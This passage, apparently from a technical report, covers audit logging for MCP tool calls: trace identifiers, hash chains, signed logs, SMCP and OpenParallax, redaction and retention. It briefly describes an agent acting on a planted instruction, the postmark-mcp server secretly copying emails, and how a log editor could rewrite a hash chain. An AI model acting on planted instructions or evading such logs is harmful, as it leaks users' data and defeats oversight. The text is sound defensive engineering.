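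Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's conventions replaced `gen_ai.system`, the attribute for the company behind a model, with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tells developers whose software follows version 1.36 or earlier to keep the old names as the default and offer the new ones as a setting. Two programs in one company could therefore use different names for the same thing, so it helps if each log entry records which version it follows. OWASP's *Lack of Audit and Telemetry* (2025) treats missing schema versions as a warning sign.

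Software that supports OpenTelemetry may also leave out important attributes. In a GitHub issue about FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers and clients, the user strawgate found that its spans lacked the standard tool name, the request `id` and `error.type`. FastMCP may have since fixed this. An operator can check any such library by calling a tool that is certain to fail and looking at the resulting span.

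A company's monitoring system may also be inadequate as an audit log, because these systems often keep only a sample of traces to save money. A sample is enough to find a slow server, but it could easily omit the one call an investigator needs.

### Trace identifiers

A *trace* is the set of spans that belong to one task. Programs connect their spans by passing along an identifier in a format from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets many web standards. The July 2026 revision of MCP reserves a field for it in `_meta`. With the specification's example value, the field looks like this:

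```json
"traceparent": "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
```

The `00` is the format version. The next 32 characters identify the whole trace, and the 16 after those identify the span the request came from. The final `01` means the sender marked the trace for recording.

When the user asks for articles about otters, the host creates a trace identifier, which the client includes in the `tools/call` request. The server keeps this trace identifier but creates a new span identifier for its own work, and it passes both on if it queries another service. If all these programs send their spans to one monitoring system, the whole task appears there as a single tree, according to the release-candidate post (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

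Several MCP libraries did this before the revision. According to the Model Context Protocol project's proposal that standardised the field, the exact name matters because the connection between two developers' spans would break if one called the field `traceparent` and the other added a prefix.

Tracing may not show what happens inside a third-party server. The field is optional, the server may ignore it, and its operator doesn't have to share the server's spans. But if the operator does cooperate in an investigation, both sides can look up the same identifier instead of matching entries by time and content.

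The revision also reserves a field called `baggage`, which applications can use to pass along any key-value pairs. An application that put an employee's name there could send it to every third-party server the agent uses. A random trace identifier is enough to connect the records, and the company can record in its own log which employee that identifier corresponds to.

### Grouping calls without a session

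OWASP's list of essential fields includes a session identifier, and OpenTelemetry's old list has `mcp.session.id`, but servers that follow the July 2026 revision no longer have a protocol session to record. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, first ran its MCP server without sessions, its staff could no longer tell which clients were making which calls. They started issuing session identifiers just to analyse usage.

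Grouping calls by connection isn't a safe substitute. Model Context Protocol states that a running stdio server doesn't correspond to a single conversation, because a client may send it unrelated requests from several tasks.

A trace identifier can group the calls for one task across all the servers involved, but only if the host uses the same trace for the whole task instead of starting a new one for each call.

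The host's own conversation identifier covers a longer period, so it is probably the best choice for finding harmful combinations of calls. An agent might read a planted instruction while answering one question and act on it while answering the next. A logger inside the host can record this identifier directly, but a gateway can record it only if the host sends it.

Some calls also contain a handle, the kind of identifier that replaced sessions under Alexander's *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (2026). An investigator can use the shopping-basket identifier, for example, to find every call that changed the basket, even across different conversations. But the otter search has no handle, and one server's handles are usually meaningless to another.

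### Why MCP's Logging feature was not an audit log

MCP's deprecated Logging feature carries only a server's messages about its own work. It doesn't keep a record of calls, though its name can suggest that it does. Each message has one of eight severity levels, from "debug" to "emergency". In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026), a server reports that it couldn't connect to a database.

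A server may send these messages only if the client asks for them in the request, and even then it doesn't have to. The specification also bans passwords and personal information from the messages. That is sensible for debugging, but a server that follows the rule must leave out the arguments that matter most after a data leak. A malicious server could also send messages that falsely suggest nothing is wrong.

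Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, argued that MCP's logging feature duplicated mature logging systems and added work for every client and server for little value. The MCP project recommends that stdio servers write logs to their error channel instead, and that developers use OpenTelemetry for structured data. According to the project's documentation for its official Python SDK, nothing in the protocol replaces the feature.

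Messages on the error channel still come from the server whose work they describe. OpenTelemetry can record calls independently of the server, but only if the host, the client or an intermediary creates the spans.

### Detecting edits with a hash chain

A log in an ordinary file is easy to edit. A hash chain makes edits detectable by including in each entry a digest of the one before. If *e*ᵢ is the text of entry *i* and *d*ᵢ is its digest, then

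*d*ᵢ = H(*d*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and ‖ means that the two pieces of text are joined. The first entry uses a fixed starting value, *d*₀. Here is a chain of three calls, with invented digests cut to six characters:

| Entry | Call | Previous digest | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search`, "otters" | `000000` | `7c1f0a` |
| 2 | `send_email`, to Ana | `7c1f0a` | `e45b92` |
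| 3 | `search`, "beavers" | `e45b92` | `19d7c3` |

Suppose someone changes the recipient in entry 2 from Ana to Ben. A checking program combines `7c1f0a` with the new text and gets, say, `b806f4`. The log has `e45b92`, so the program reports an edit.

A more careful editor would also replace entry 2's digest with `b806f4`. But entry 3 would still have `e45b92` as its previous digest, so the mismatch would move to entry 3. The editor could then update entry 3 and recalculate its digest, perhaps as `52ae61`, and every row would match. The only remaining sign of the edit would be that the chain ends in `52ae61` instead of `19d7c3`, which nobody would notice without a copy of the old value stored elsewhere.

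A copy of the latest digest also guards against a simpler attack, deleting entries from the end of the log. If someone deletes the last of three entries, the first two still form a valid chain, so the deletion is undetectable without a separate record of where the log ended.

#### What a valid chain can't show

A valid hash chain shows that the entries are consistent with one another, but not that they are true. In the postmark-mcp attack, the server sent an email and returned a confirmation that omitted the hidden recipient. A hash chain would have preserved that misleading result. Maxwell acknowledges the same limit for signed logs.

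A valid chain also does not show that the log is complete. If the logger stops for a day, it can resume from the last digest and the chain will still be valid. Calls that bypass the logger never enter the chain. To find missing calls, an investigator needs either a second source, such as the server's own log, or regular entries confirming that the logger was running.

Finally, someone with full control of the log can replace the whole chain, as the careful editor did above. Making this harder requires a secret, a separate copy or both.

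### Signatures and separate storage

Anyone can calculate a digest, but creating a digital signature requires a private key. Other people can check the signature with the matching public key, but they can't use that key to create new signatures. If the logger signs every entry, someone who alters an entry can't produce a valid signature for the new version without the private key.

The protection depends on where the key is kept. Epistemic Guard holds it in the wrapper's process and removes it from the environment settings that the tool server would otherwise inherit. If the key is in a file, a server running under the same user account may be able to read it, so Maxwell recommends running the wrapper under a separate account or in a container when the local code isn't trustworthy. Someone who controls the operating system could still take the key and sign a false history. Nitro, the logger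 described in the previous section, protects entries made before such a break-in by continually replacing its keys.

An investigator also needs to know that the public key is genuine. If the key is in the same folder as the log, an attacker could replace the entries, signatures and key together. Epistemic Guard's checking program can therefore check the log against a public key stored elsewhere.

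Maxwell reports these tests of the signed log:

| Test | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change the contents of a signed record | 200 | The program rejected all 200 |
| Add entries from four threads at once | 100 | All 100 formed a valid chain |
| Reuse entries from another session, reorder entries or insert invalid numbers | 4 | The program rejected all 4 |
| Edit the log from the 40-call wrapper test | 1 | The program rejected it |

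The developer ran these tests on local servers to check that the software follows its own rules. The tests don't show how well it withstands an attacker who has broken into the machine.

Epistemic Guard also arranges its entries in a *Merkle tree*. The program combines the entries' digests in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one digest is left. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of 200, a company must provide only that entry and at most eight digests. An outside investigator can then confirm that the entry belongs without reading the other 199, which may be about other people.

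Signatures don't stop anyone from deleting a log, so OWASP recommends storage that accepts new data but doesn't allow changes, such as Amazon's S3 Object Lock. It also recommends that two people approve any deletion, and that organisations try to tamper with their own logs to see whether an alarm goes off. The user's machine should send log entries elsewhere quickly, since an attacker can alter any that it hasn't yet sent.

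For many companies, promptly copying the log to storage that the agent's account can't change will matter more than adding a hash chain. A chain is most useful when the people who run that storage may be under suspicion, or when the company has to convince an outsider that the log hasn't been altered.

### SMCP and OpenParallax

Two published designs build records or protections into the agent's wider system. In *SMCP*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose an extension of MCP in which every user, agent and server registers for an identity code. Each tool call includes an identifier for the user's task and a list of who delegated the work to whom. If an employee asks one agent for a report and that agent passes the job to another, the log shows the whole sequence. This could solve the problems of the missing user and the missing session.

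Their sample log entry records an agent's request for sales figures. Besides the usual fields, it contains a risk level and the decision to allow the request on condition that the tool removes personal information. These two details would help an investigator find out why the system permitted a call.

The tool service signs the sample entry. If that service is under suspicion, its signature proves who wrote the entry but not that it is accurate. The paper allows a security gateway to sign tool responses instead, which would be better for third-party servers. The sample entry also has no digest of the previous entry, so its signature alone wouldn't reveal that an entry had been deleted.

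Hou and colleagues present a worked example and a table that matches SMCP's features to known risks, but report no experiments. They list working reference software as a future step. Third-party server operators would also need to register and adopt SMCP, so a company can't simply install it today.

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026), which has a working implementation called OpenParallax, assumes that an attacker may fully control the model. The model runs in one process and can only propose actions. A separate process checks each proposal before carrying it out, and the agent can't change that process's rules. A logger could benefit from the same separation. OpenParallax also saves the system's state before a destructive action so that an operator can undo it, which an ordinary log doesn't allow.

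To test the design, Fokou bypassed the model and sent 280 harmful tool calls directly to the checking process. The process blocked 98.9% of them in its default configuration, with no false alarms, and all of them in its strictest configuration. These tests measured only blocking, so they don't show whether a log is accurate or complete.

### Passwords and personal data

A log that gathers private emails, customer records and passwords in one place is useful to investigators and attractive to thieves. There are four common ways to reduce the risk:

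| Approach | What an investigator still has | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full capture with restricted access | The exact text of every call and result | A break-in or a careless employee can expose everything |
| Redaction | The structure and most of the text | The filter can miss secrets or remove evidence |
| Digests only | A way to confirm that a copy from elsewhere is genuine | The text is gone if nobody else kept it |
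| Short retention | Everything recent and nothing older | Some attacks come to light too late |

If a company learns it has been using postmark-mcp, its logging choices determine what it can find out. Full capture lets its staff read every email that went through the server and list the passwords that need changing. Redaction lets them see the recipients and most of the text. Digests alone let them check whether a particular saved email went through the server, but they can't reconstruct emails that nobody saved. A seven-day limit would already have deleted the first two days of entries by the time the public warning appeared, nine days after the malicious release.

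#### Redaction

Redaction should happen before the log reaches permanent storage, because deleting a password from the log later doesn't delete it from backups. Chi suggests replacing an API key with a note such as `[REDACTED:32chars]` instead of a blank. The note shows that a value was there and how long it was, which can help someone work out whether the agent sent the right key. Revealing the length matters little for a long random key but is riskier for a short password.

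Chi recommends redacting the log in a single pass with text patterns, and failing closed if redaction fails. Patterns work well for keys with a recognisable format but will miss a password in an ordinary sentence. They also need to be applied to tool results, since a customer lookup may return a national identity number that nobody expected.

Where possible, the filter should replace a sensitive value with the same stand-in each time it appears. OWASP calls this tokenising and recommends it for user identifiers. If the same customer appears in twelve calls, an investigator can see that the calls are related without learning the customer's name. OWASP also warns against switching off large parts of the log to address privacy concerns.

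#### Digests

A digest takes up little space, so it is a good choice for large results if the host's transcript has the full version.

Logging a digest of a value instead of the value itself gives weak protection if the value is short or predictable. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possibilities, so anyone can calculate all the digests and find the one that matches. A keyed digest, which requires a secret key to calculate, prevents this as long as the key stays safe.

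Epistemic Guard's records hold the full arguments of each call but only a digest of the result. A company could store the results separately and delete them later without breaking the chain. A password in the arguments is a bigger problem, because removing it from a signed entry looks the same as tampering. Anyone who signs the arguments should therefore redact secrets such as passwords first.

#### Retention

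Chi suggests keeping entries readily searchable for 90 days and in cheaper storage for a year, but offers no evidence for these numbers and notes that privacy law may require different ones. Hou and colleagues allow each tool to have its own rules. In their sales example, the log must keep summaries of the arguments and result for at least 365 days. Separate rules make sense because a payment tool's records need to be kept longer than those of a tool that searches public articles.

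The fields don't all need to be kept for the same length of time. The time, user, server, tool, outcome and digests are usually less sensitive than the full text, so a company could keep them for a year or more and delete the arguments and results after a few months. If someone later discovers an old attack, the company could still tell which users and servers were involved, though perhaps not what data they lost. The retention periods must meet any legal minimum, such as the AI Act's six months for high-risk systems, and a company needs a way to suspend automatic deletion as soon as an investigation begins.
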